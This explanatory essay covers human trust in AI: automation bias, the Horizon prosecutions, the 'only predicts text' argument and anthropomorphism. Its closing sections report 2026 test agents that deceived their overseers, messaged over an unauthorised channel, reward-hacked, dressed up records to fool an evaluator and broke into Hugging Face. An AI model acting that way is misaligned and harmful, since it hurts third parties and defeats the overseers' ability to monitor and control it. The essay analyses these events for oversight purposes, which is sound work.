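The theory also predicts that human-like design, by making a system seem to act for itself, leads people to judge whether the system is trustworthy rather than whether its maker is. INSEAD Knowledge compares such a system to a puppet, whose strings are harder to notice the more animated it is. A customer who is deciding whether David means well may forget to ask what the bank earns from the funds he recommends. Human-like design would then misdirect trust even if the total amount of trust stayed the same.

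The betrayal argument is a theoretical model that experiments on design have not yet tested. Yang and colleagues' participants delegated less to a program with a name, as the model would predict, but the researchers suggest this happened because an almost human machine makes people uneasy. A direct test would give people either a plain assistant or a human-like one, have both make the same mistakes, and compare how often each group hands over the next task. Dreyfuss and Raux came close with their parenting chatbot, but they varied the kind of mistake and kept the design the same.

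## Trust in machines as objective and exact

People can also put too much trust in a program that has no name, face or friendly manner. The payroll clerk in the first section, who trusts a chatbot's arithmetic, relies on the machine heuristic. People recognize from some cue, such as the label "AI" or a figure with two decimal places, that a machine produced a result. This brings to mind a stereotype of machines as neutral, precise and tireless, and people who accept it see little reason to check the result.

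Whether to check depends on a small calculation. If *p* is the chance that the system is right, *L* the loss that a check would prevent and *K* the cost of checking, then a check that catches every mistake is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *K*.

For the contract summary, a mistake costs $400 (the $100 of lost value plus the $300 of harm) and a check costs $10, so checking is worthwhile if the system errs in more than 2.5 percent of summaries. Someone who believes it errs once in a thousand summaries will skip the check. If the true rate is 15 percent, skipping loses an average of $50 per summary, after subtracting the $10 saved. The mistaken belief also tends to last, because people who don't check rarely find the mistakes that would correct it.

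*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses the term *automation bias* for trusting a system completely without checking its results. This behaviour can come from the machine heuristic, which is a belief, but also from boredom or a deadline.

Trusting an AI without checking its answers can make people much less accurate. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people answered 27 percent of questions correctly on their own, but only 9 percent when they could consult an AI that gave wrong advice. The share who admitted that they did not know fell from 44 percent to 3 percent. Offering money helped a little, raising accuracy to 16 percent and admissions of ignorance to 8 percent. Because the AI's advice was wrong, these figures show the worst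 case of unchecked trust. The experiment also doesn't show whether people deferred because the advice came from a machine or because it gave them a ready answer, which a confident friend could also have supplied.

### More confidence for the same behaviour

In seven experiments reported in *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, Colombatto and Fleming asked participants to judge how confident another agent was in its decisions, from clues such as how quickly it responded. They kept the agent's behaviour the same and changed only whether it was described as an AI or a person, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the answers. Participants attributed more confidence to the AI. The gap appeared in tasks involving visual perception and general knowledge, and was smaller when the agent had to categorise emotions, a more subjective task.

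Colombatto and Fleming traced the gap to what participants already believed about the agents' abilities. Some of the extra confidence may therefore be reasonable, since anyone with good reason to think a machine is more accurate should also expect it to be more confident. But people may have formed that belief from calculators and databases, then applied it to a system that works quite differently. Colombatto said in HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* that people giving advice usually convey how sure they are, and that these cues are missing with AI.

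People may assume that a machine is better than a person even after being told it isn't. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which people became less sure of their own judgments when they thought their partner was a machine, even though researchers had told them it performed at the same level as a human. The researchers speculate that participants assumed it was better anyway.

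Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, went further and told some people that an AI would make them do worse. Participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. They wore electrodes and believed that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress levels during half the trials, but there was no AI. About half read that the system was reliable and had improved earlier users' performance, and the others read that it was unreliable and had made users make mistakes and feel more stressed. Both groups expected to do better with the system switched on.

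That study analysed data from only 64 people, but an online replication with 95 gave the same result. Participants may have doubted that anyone would build an AI to hinder them, so faith in machines may not fully explain the finding. It still suggests that a written warning does little to lower high expectations. Similarly, the plainer wording that Hou and colleagues tested barely changed their readers' opinions.

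People also overestimate language models. Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist who led a study at the University of California, Irvine, uses the term "calibration gap" for the difference between what the models can answer correctly and what people think they can. According to UC Irvine (2025), explanations that convey how uncertain a model is can help users tell right answers from wrong ones. But the stated uncertainty has to be accurate. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that people followed highly confident recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong, and that low or badly calibrated confidence led people to reject accurate ones. If a developer made every answer sound hesitant, users would therefore trust some wrong answers less but also reject some correct ones.

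### An obvious pattern that people missed

Researchers at Penn State University showed people a mock training set for an AI that recognises emotions, in which every happy face was white and every unhappy face was Black. Most participants did not notice the pattern, Penn State reports, although a system trained on such a set could learn to treat race as a sign of mood. Even if people trust machines because they never see inside them, showing them the training data may not help them spot the flaws.

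*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), the paper on this research, adds that people used the AI's performance to judge whether it was biased. Black participants saw more bias than others did when all the unhappy faces were Black. S. Shyam Sundar, who led the study, attributes the general failure to notice bias to the machine heuristic. Rogers, in *PSU study*, quotes him saying that participants "thought the system was simply doing its job" of telling happy faces from sad ones. Even when the AI labelled a smiling Black person unhappy, many treated it as a one-time failure.

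Inattention is another possible cause, besides faith in machines. People who look through photographs for happy and sad faces may pay no attention to race, whoever chose the pictures. Black participants noticed more, which suggests that attention mattered. A comparison with photographs for training human staff would help to separate the two explanations. Either way, publishing training data would not by itself protect users, since most participants overlooked a pattern far cruder than any a real company is likely to leave visible.

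### Accurate but without judgement

Machines that seem exact because they follow rules may also seem unable to weigh a complicated case. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) use "positive machine heuristic" for the belief that an algorithm is more objective and precise than a person, and "negative machine heuristic" for the belief that it lacks human judgement.

In one study, 291 American adults saw simulated social-media posts with news headlines that a fact-checker had marked as false. The fact-checker was an AI for some participants and a human for others. One version of the fact-check cited information that contradicted the post, another pointed to suspicious wording, and the third gave no reason. Each participant saw one of the six combinations, so about 48 people saw each one.

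Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* reports that participants trusted the AI and the human fact-checkers about equally. They assumed that the AI was objective and accurate, which raised their trust in it, but also that it lacked human judgement, which lowered their trust. These effects can cancel out, leaving average trust unchanged. Mengqi Liao, the first author, thinks this is why studies that only compare trust in AI with trust in humans keep getting inconsistent results.

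People trusted AI more to scan posts for telltale wording and humans more to piece evidence together. When a fact-checker cited contradictory evidence, people found the reasoning easier to understand, but they were also more likely to think that an algorithm lacked the necessary judgement. A clear explanation can therefore lower trust by drawing attention to a task that people think machines do badly.

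Liao and colleagues measured these beliefs rather than assigning them, so participants may have described a fact-checker as objective because they already trusted it. The experiment also does not show how much trust the AI deserved. Sundar thinks AI can be much better than people at sifting evidence from many sources, "despite what people think". If he is right, the participants' division of labour partly reflected too little trust in AI.

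### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists call it *algorithm aversion* when people prefer human judgement even where an algorithm does better. The best-known experiments found it in people who had just seen the algorithm make a mistake. *Algorithm appreciation* is the opposite, a preference for the algorithm's judgement. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that appreciation is most common in analytical and predictive tasks, where people see machines as more objective or consistent.

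These findings are compatible. Someone may prefer an algorithm's sales forecast until the algorithm makes a bad error, and never want its opinion of a poem. The smaller gap that Colombatto and Fleming found for emotions and the division that Liao and colleagues found between scanning and weighing evidence fit the same pattern. People seem to consider what kind of competence a task requires, and then whether it matches their idea of what machines can do.

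People also differ in how strongly they believe that machines are objective and exact, a belief known as the machine heuristic. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short true or false claim on the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Overall, people did not rate the two sources significantly differently on credibility, objectivity, bias or accuracy. A difference appeared only among those who strongly endorsed the machine heuristic, and only in an analysis the researchers added afterwards.

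People who endorsed the heuristic also rated sources more highly whether or not the source was a machine, so the questionnaire may partly measure how trusting a person is. Jung and colleagues suggest that people now recognise the label "AI" but no longer let it change their evaluation. If so, older findings on both aversion and appreciation may overstate the label's effect today.

One would expect the label to matter most in moral judgement, because people see machines as lacking empathy and moral understanding. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, had people read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by humans and some by language models. Participants guessed the source of each justification and said whether they agreed with the justification. They guessed right more often than they would have by chance, but less than 75 percent of the time.

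Participants did not prefer the human justifications overall, and in especially difficult moral cases they favoured the machine-written ones. Yet they agreed less with any justification they believed came from an AI, including those that people had written. They may have marked down judgements because of the supposed source, or they may have guessed "AI" because they disliked an argument, since they tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning. Assigning the labels at random would settle this. Calling the lower agreement undertrust would also require knowing which moral judgements were right.

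### A legal presumption that computers work

Institutions can adopt the machine heuristic as a rule, which then binds even people who do not believe it. English criminal law once had the opposite rule. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a statement in a computer-produced document from being used as evidence of a fact unless the computer was shown to have been working properly, or any fault was shown not to have affected the document. It also had to be shown that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate.

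The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal the section without replacing it. Parliament did so in a 1999 Act, and from 2000 courts applied a common-law presumption instead. In the classic form given by Green (2023) in *Computer says guilty*, courts presume that "mechanical instruments were in order" at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts it more bluntly as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

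A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly. The side relying on the software must then prove that it was. But a fault can be hard to show. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the barrister Paul Marshall argues that the Law Commission made a "colossal" error by assuming that most computer errors are visible to the operator and result from what the operator typed. If both assumptions were true, the operator would be well placed to report a fault, but when a bug is hidden, the operator can report only that the total is wrong.

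### The Horizon prosecutions

The Law Commission consulted the Post Office, among other organisations. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* recounts that the Post Office's criminal law division called the old requirement "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and supported a presumption that the machine was in working order. At about the time the law changed, the Post Office introduced Horizon, a system made by Fujitsu, to handle its branches' accounts.

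Horizon was ordinary accounting software. It did not learn from data, and nobody presented it as intelligent. Some of its bugs made branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters, who ran the branches, cover these shortfalls. It could prosecute them itself, without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service, and it used Horizon's figures as evidence of theft, fraud and false accounting.

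The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the reported number of convictions between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900, or over 50 a year. Computer Weekly gives an average of six a year from 1991 until Horizon arrived. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the presumption, because the new rule and the faulty software arrived together. The software's false shortfalls would have led to more accusations even under the old rule.

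Subpostmasters could say that the computer was wrong, but they could not examine it. The records that might have proved them right belonged to the Post Office, which was prosecuting them, and its supplier. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office knew of bugs invisible to operators but did not disclose them. Stephen Mason, a retired barrister, wrote in Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* that defendants usually faced an insurmountable challenge, citing the trial of the subpostmistress Seema Misra. Lee Castleton, who fought the Post Office in a civil case, went bankrupt.

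In December 2019, after hundreds of subpostmasters had sued together, the High Court judge Peter Fraser concluded that errors in Horizon could have caused the apparent shortfalls. Appeal judges began to overturn convictions, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest on 24 May 2024.

People disagree about how much of this to attribute to the presumption. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted it. The presumption could still have mattered by relieving the prosecution of having to prove that Horizon was working. Under section 69, a prosecutor who concealed known faults might also have misled a court, but would have had to make a positive case that Horizon was working, which the defence could have challenged.

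Some older convictions suggest that section 69 was not a complete safeguard. By May 2026, three appeals over software the Post Office had used before Horizon had reached the Court of Appeal, and the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice was examining about 30 more cases, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*. The Post Office was contesting the appeals. Most of these convictions probably date from when the prosecution still had to show that its computer worked, so if they were wrong, that requirement did not prevent them.

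### Where reform stands

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption. It proposed that any reform should cover material generated by software, including AI, but exclude breathalyser readings and material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The main objection to a broader change is that almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence, so proving that every device worked could delay them all. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records the reply of Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, that the law can hardly leave computer evidence unexamined if it is so pervasive.

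In February 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill, then withdrew the amendment. In March she brought a narrower version, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Most routine evidence would have needed no extra proof. Lord Keen, for the Conservatives, said the need to remove the presumption was "now clear".

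Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, after the minister indicated that she preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, accepted that route, with some reluctance because it would leave the presumption in place. He also cited the minister's account of stricter rules abroad. French criminal courts still function, for instance, even though France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered.

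The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee had computer evidence on its agenda on 1 May. Its *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, left the parts on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged. The presumption therefore survived both attempts in Parliament and that round of new rules.

### Why the presumption suits learned systems even less

It is fairly clear what it means for accounting software to work properly. The program should add up the transactions correctly, and if it produces a false shortfall, something has gone wrong that an engineer could in principle find and fix. A machine-learning system can work exactly as its developers intended and still give a wrong answer, because it was built to be right most of the time. A court that presumes such a system was working properly therefore still knows little about whether its output is true.

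Suppose the police compare a picture from a security camera with 100,000 photographs, one of which shows the culprit. The software always recognises the culprit but wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000, so it will return the culprit and about ten others. If there is no other evidence, each match has about a 1 in 11 chance, or 9 percent, of being correct. The software has not malfunctioned, so a defendant who tried to rebut the presumption that it was working properly would find no fault.

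PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, told the Ministry of Justice that the errors of such systems are important evidence for the defence. It wants the prosecution and software developers to bear the burden of proving reliability. In one respect that could be easier than it was for Horizon, because a laboratory can test a face-recognition system on thousands of known faces and count its mistakes, while nobody can run a large program through every possible situation. The count is useful in court only if the test resembled the case, since a system that does well on passport photographs may do badly on a blurred face at night.

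American judges have considered treating machine output more like an expert's opinion. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed that machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness should meet the standard for expert testimony if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet it. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments. In May 2026 the committee revised the proposal and held it for further study.

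British police will use AI at an earlier stage, where its mistakes are harder to see. In July 2026 the government accepted recommendations to legislate for AI that helps officers sort and summarise evidence. The average fraud case has more than 4 million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, so human reviewers miss things too. But when Horizon showed a false shortfall, the subpostmaster knew which figure to dispute, whereas if an AI passes over an email that would have cleared a defendant, the defence may never learn that the email exists. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* adds that such an omission may result from a company's training data and ranking methods, which the prosecutor did not choose and may not be able to inspect.

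## The claim that AI only predicts text

English courts presumed that Horizon was right because it was a computer, but people can also dismiss an AI system for the same reason. They argue that a large language model only predicts text, so it cannot really follow a contract or pursue a goal. The shopkeeper in the first section reasons this way when he works through a supplier's email with a dictionary, and if he is wrong, he loses an evening. Someone who supervises AI agents and reasons the same way may leave them unwatched.

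Step by step, the argument is:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text.
2. A system does only what its developers trained it to do, so a language model only predicts text.
3. A system can predict text without understanding it, by learning which words tend to follow which.
4. When a model seems to understand, then, its readers are supplying the understanding themselves, as ELIZA's users did.

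The argument rests on a point about evidence, and it can hold even if prediction is hard and the results are good. When a person talks fluently about tax law, listeners can fairly assume that she understands some of it, because people seldom learn to talk that way otherwise. A network trained on millions of pages about tax law might produce fluent text about it whether or not it understood anything. If fluent text is about as probable without understanding as with it, fluency is little or no evidence either way.

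### What the "stochastic parrots" paper claimed

The best-known slogan for this view comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) They described a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms according to probability, without reference to meaning. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this was only one part of a broader critique. Bender and her colleagues also covered the size of the models, the origins of their training data and the harm that human-like synthetic text can do.

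Other slogans also began as narrower claims. "A blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web" was an analogy with image compression, and "bullshit generators" used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of bullshit as indifference to truth. Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, argues that such phrases become folk theories when people take them out of context and treat one real feature of the models as a full account of what they are or could become. Researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too.

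The claim about meaning does not by itself imply that a model will do badly at any particular task. In a January 2026 essay for Tech Policy Press, Bender and Nanna Inie, who led the experiment with paired product descriptions, wrote that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. On that view, no achievement by a model could count against the claim. But the claim also does not change *p* in the delegation rule, so an office cannot use it to decide whether to delegate its contract summaries.

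Bender and Inie also argue that human-like descriptions hide important limitations of these systems. That is a testable claim about performance, and it needs evidence of actual failures, not just the fact that a model predicts text.

### How much a training objective settles

The second step of the argument infers what the system does from what developers reward. Writing out the training penalty makes the size of the gap between the two easier to see. If the network gives probability *q* to the piece of text that actually comes next, the penalty is −ln *q*, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty.

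Suppose the training text includes "4,817 + 2,596 = 7,413" and, for simplicity, that the network predicts one digit at a time. A network that has learned only that digits follow an equals sign gives each correct digit a 10 percent chance, for a penalty of 2.3. A network that can add might give it 99 percent, for a penalty of 0.01. Memorising won't help much, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and most of the sums in training will be new. But memorising works just as well as adding for the few sums that appear repeatedly.

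The objective is the same whether the network learns to add or to remember, so it does not reveal which the network learned. Similarly, knowing that natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring does not reveal that some of their descendants can do geometry. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, David Bau, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Northeastern University, says developers know that they strengthen a network's connections when it gets answers right, but not how it comes to get them right. His field is trying to find out. Researchers can record billions of signals inside a network within minutes, but they then have to work out what information those signals carry and which of it the network uses.

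*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls the appeal to a model's origins the etiological strategy. Critics who use it offer a causal account of training in place of the explanation that the model believes or understands something. The paper concludes that the strategy can weaken the case for attributing a mind to a model but cannot defeat it. These critics tend to assume what they need to show, that a system with such a history could not also have beliefs. When the paper appeared, two of its four authors worked at Google, which sells language models, but this does not affect whether their argument is sound.

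The second step therefore needs its own evidence, though none of this shows that a given model understands arithmetic, let alone contracts.

### What follows from a failure

Critics can supply that evidence by pointing to mistakes. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy and compare it to a tutor's doubts about a student who does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. Someone who understood arithmetic should have passed both, so the tutor begins to wonder whether the student memorised the answers.

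The tutor's reasoning is sound only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. When a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", an equally good explanation is that it receives the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than letter by letter. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore liken the mistake to a problem of perception rather than reasoning. People also have blind spots that nobody takes as proof of general incapacity. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Smaller and earlier language models often gave the same answer.

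If defenders can use this reply to blame every mistake on an obstacle that hid an ability, no mistake will ever show that the ability is missing. To be credible, such an explanation has to predict further mistakes. The explanation about pieces of text predicts that models will have trouble with other spelling puzzles, but gives no reason to expect trouble with the terms of a lease.

An ability that a chatbot has but cannot use on a task is worth little to someone delegating that task. A shop that needs letters counted loses the same money whether its chatbot cannot count or has no access to the individual letters. But a manager who knows the cause of the mistake can still give the chatbot work that the problem does not affect.

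### What further training and tools add

Even if the second step were true of a network that had only learned to continue text, few people use such a network. Lin stresses that the further training that turns a network into an assistant changes the same numbers that store its knowledge and skills. Many people picture this training as a removable safety filter over a neutral core, so they overlook the values it can add and the abilities it can weaken.

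The software around the model also changes what it can do. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of completing each step of a ten-step task, and every step has to succeed. Its chance of finishing is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 percent. Then suppose a program tests each step, catches every failure and lets the agent retry once with the same chance of success. Each step now succeeds 99 percent of the time, and the whole task about 90 percent of the time. In both versions the model only predicts the next piece of text, so an office that estimated *p* from that fact alone could not tell which system usually succeeds.

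Lin found the narrower picture of AI in academic publishers' rules. As of April 2026, the Association for Psychological Science warned authors that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Some models do this, but it depends on the system's instructions, its tools and how somebody checks the result. An author who takes the warning as a fact about all language models has no reason to consider these factors, which Lin would have the policy address.

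Lin also rejects the belief that models are budding minds. Lin argues that fluent style is not evidence of beliefs or desires, and that people should describe what a system can do in terms of tasks, keeping competence separate from agency. This is easier with a chatbot that answers one question than with an agent. Lin grants that when software feeds the results of a model's actions back to it, the loop as a whole can work as a controller that makes decisions. Anyone who oversees such a loop needs to know which decisions it will make, and they can't learn that from a list of tasks it performs well.

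### Arithmetic and goals as descriptions of the same system

A system can be accurately described at more than one level. For example, an ant trail can be described as a line of pheromones or as a route to food. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, uses the example of the chess program Stockfish. One can explain a move by saying that Stockfish multiplied certain numbers or that it was trying to protect its king. Both explanations are true, but the second is more useful to an opponent.

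The higher-level account also shows what stays the same when the details change. A programming agent asked to repair the same program twice may write different text, try different repairs and run into different errors, yet finish with a working program both times. Someone who had only a list of the arithmetic operations from each run would have trouble seeing what the two runs had in common.

The claim that a chess program is protecting its king needs its own evidence. Knowing that it is a program that multiplies numbers neither proves the claim nor rules it out. Dennett proposed to settle the matter by checking whether the claim helps predict the program's moves.

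### Dennett's intentional stance

Chen and colleagues based their three videos on Dennett's distinction between predicting a thing's behavior from its physical workings, from its design, and from the beliefs and goals one attributes to it. An observer who takes the last approach, called the intentional stance, works out what the system's goals are and what it ought to believe given its information, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those goals. The observer need not settle whether the beliefs are real, because the method is worth using if it predicts well.

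If only one of 30 legal moves prevents checkmate on the next turn, someone who assumes that the chess engine Stockfish is trying not to lose can predict its move within seconds. Predicting it from the arithmetic would mean doing the calculation, which amounts to running Stockfish again. Where five moves are equally good, this intentional stance narrows the choice to those five, and only the calculation shows which one Stockfish will play.

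The stance works best when a system keeps reaching the same result by different routes and the observer knows what information the system has. It works badly when behaviour depends on how developers built the system. Someone who treats a chatbot as a reader would expect it to count letters correctly, while someone who knows that it receives text in pieces larger than single letters would expect mistakes. Similarly, a manager who corrects a chatbot's figures on Monday, as she would a trainee's, may expect it to remember the correction on Tuesday. But using a model does not change its parameters, so the correction is lost when a new conversation starts unless the product stores it elsewhere.

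Treating a chatbot as a human spokesman also misled several newsrooms in January 2026. They reported that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, was fixing its safeguards after users had made non-consensual sexualised images with it. According to *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026), xAI had announced no such fixes. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and Reuters journalists apparently took the resulting post for a company statement, which other outlets then adapted. Unlike a spokesman's apology, which usually gives reporters some information about what the company has found, the post reflected only the user's request.

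The journalists could have avoided the mistake without giving up the intentional stance. They could have asked what Grok was aiming to do, which was probably to satisfy a request for an apology. Instead, they treated it as an employee with access to what its company knew. Taking the intentional stance means attributing information and aims to a system. Attributing human loyalties, moods or responsibilities to it goes further, and each of these needs separate evidence.

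### What the replies leave open about consciousness

If all these replies succeed, they remove one argument against attributing beliefs and goals to language models, but they do not show that a model feels anything. For example, people predict the chess engine Stockfish very well from the intentional stance, but hardly anyone thinks it suffers when it loses.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the ordinary habit of saying a model knows or wants something gives some support to the claim that it does, though other evidence can overturn it. They restrict this to states that can be understood in undemanding terms, such as knowledge, belief and desire, and call for much more caution about consciousness, meaning felt experience. Their position is closer to Lin's than the labels suggest. If believing that a shop closes at six requires little more than using that information to plan and answer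 questions, such a belief resembles what Lin would call a competence.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues that AI will never be conscious. Goedecke, who writes about software, replies that nobody knows whether conscious artificial minds are possible and that philosophical theories cannot settle the question. He thinks the answer hardly matters for predictions, since readers understand Hamlet better if they say that he wants justice, even though he is words on a page. An office choosing a system for its contract summaries can also leave the question open, because *p* is about results.

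### The dispute over "agent civilizations"

In 2026 these disagreements arose over an actual incident. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) recounts that between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing deceived their human overseers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. More than 1,200 agents were involved, many of them exchanging messages through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

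As soon as OpenAI admitted its part in the hacking, people began to argue about how to describe it. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools called it needless anthropomorphism to say that an AI agent had acted on its own, because people had switched off safeguards and instructed the agents to carry out complex attacks. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thought the autonomy was the important part because, as far as anyone could tell, the system had chosen its target by itself. They were describing different stages, since people decided to run the test and reduce the safeguards, and the agents then apparently picked Hugging Face without direction.

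The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the dispute famous on 29 August. His essay *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (Patel, 2026), which he also recorded as a video, retold two long technical reports in what he called plain English. He described three successive "civilizations" of agents and compared two important agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. In his account, agents felt frustration and became giddy with excitement, and some sacrificed themselves for the rest. According to Olson, neither report uses the word "civilizations". OpenAI's explanation was that the agents were extremely persistent on difficult tasks, communicated without authorisation, and engaged in *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

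Seth called Patel's essay "dangerously misleading". Wright (2026) reports in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* that Seth objected partly because such language could distract from OpenAI's lax security and persuade people that the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights. The economist Christian Catalini denied that the agents wanted to escape or to sacrifice themselves, and told readers to look at the commercial race between the companies instead. Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor, recommended the essay for its timeline but objected that the groups were not civilizations and that the agents had no desires.

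Patel answered in an addendum that he would call an alien species a civilization if it behaved this way, and that the behaviour was "impossible to make sense of" without concepts such as intention and collaboration. Henry Shevlin, who co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism* and had since become a philosopher at Google DeepMind, warned of "insufficient anthropomorphism". He argued that people who think of such systems only as tools will expect them to be more passive and less intelligent than they are. An OpenAI researcher known online as roon wrote that picturing "guys living in computers" would probably prepare people better for the future than the alternative.

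Someone's employer was a poor guide to how they saw AI. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, examined a theory that people at Google see AI as ordinary technology while people at Anthropic see it as human-like. Anthropic's researchers seemed to agree with one another. But Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who like Shevlin works at Google DeepMind, had urged researchers to drop words such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide". At OpenAI, roon's advice conflicted with that of the chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the human comparison understandable but insisted that the technology was a tool.

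### Which words had evidence behind them

The two camps argued about human-like language as a whole, although some of Patel's words had much better support than others. An AI-assisted essay in Venkatesh Rao's newsletter Contraptions separates three claims. The agents clearly made plans of their own. They also organised themselves to some extent, by assigning work and passing on discoveries. Nobody has shown that they invented a final goal unrelated to the task OpenAI had set. "Hierarchy" and "collaboration" therefore describe what the agents did, whereas "giddy" describes a feeling. The evidence for that feeling is that they wrote excited sentences, which a network trained on human writing might well produce without it.

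Rao's essay explains how writers come to describe AI agents in human terms. A real likeness, such as one agent leaving notes that later agents use, suggests a familiar story, the rise of a people. Leaders, loyalty and death come with that story, and readers mistake them for findings. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* calls the word "civilisation" obviously excessive but keeps the idea of organisation. It argues that the agents did not need to "want" anything, since they were responding to what their environment rewarded.

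The intentional stance, which means predicting behavior from beliefs and goals, works best when an agent acts on a false belief. Contraptions reports that agents came to share a belief that an evaluation program would examine how they had obtained their answers, and they worked hard to make their records look legitimate. The program made no such check. An observer who knew only what the environment rewarded would have found this effort baffling, but one who knew what the agents believed could have predicted it without taking a view on whether they felt worried.

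The record may exaggerate how human the agents were. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the incident, had more than 70,000 messages and files, too many for people to read in the time available, so it gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. It warned that these often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and so may have picked anecdotes that made the swarm look more impressive or better coordinated than it was. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of its computation.

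### What an overseer would have expected

Shevlin, Patel and Goedecke all defend the human comparison at least partly on the grounds that it is useful, so it is fair to ask what someone in charge of the tests would have expected under each description.

| What the overseer takes the agents to be | What the overseer would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Text predictors, or passive tools | No action beyond the assigned task | The agents organised and broke into another company |
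| Software in a poorly secured environment | Programs will use any access that staff leave open | They did, and they also divided up the work |
| Systems that pursue a reward | A search for any route to a high score, including cheating | They tried to cheat, and some gave up their own chances to help others |
| Something like a group of people | Teamwork and quarrels, and perhaps someone who warns the employer | There was teamwork and some refusal, but OpenAI's staff noticed nothing for several days |

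The view of AI as a passive tool is the worst guide to supervising agents. A supervisor who held it would have seen no reason to watch agents between assignments or to ask whether they could reach one another. Shevlin's warning is right about that view, but that view is not the only alternative to thinking of agents as people. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers called the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. A security engineer with no interest in whether AI has a mind could have asked for better isolation and closer monitoring, and might have prevented the attack.

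The human comparison explains the teamwork best, but it can give people false reassurance. An employer with 1,200 human contractors could reasonably hope that one would report a plan to rob another company. Yet Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, writes that OpenAI's employees did not know about the break-in for several days. The agents were also copies of a few models, so they may have shared weaknesses that 1,200 separately raised people would not. An overseer who expected them to exercise independent moral judgment, as 1,200 people might, would have relied on a safeguard that did not exist.

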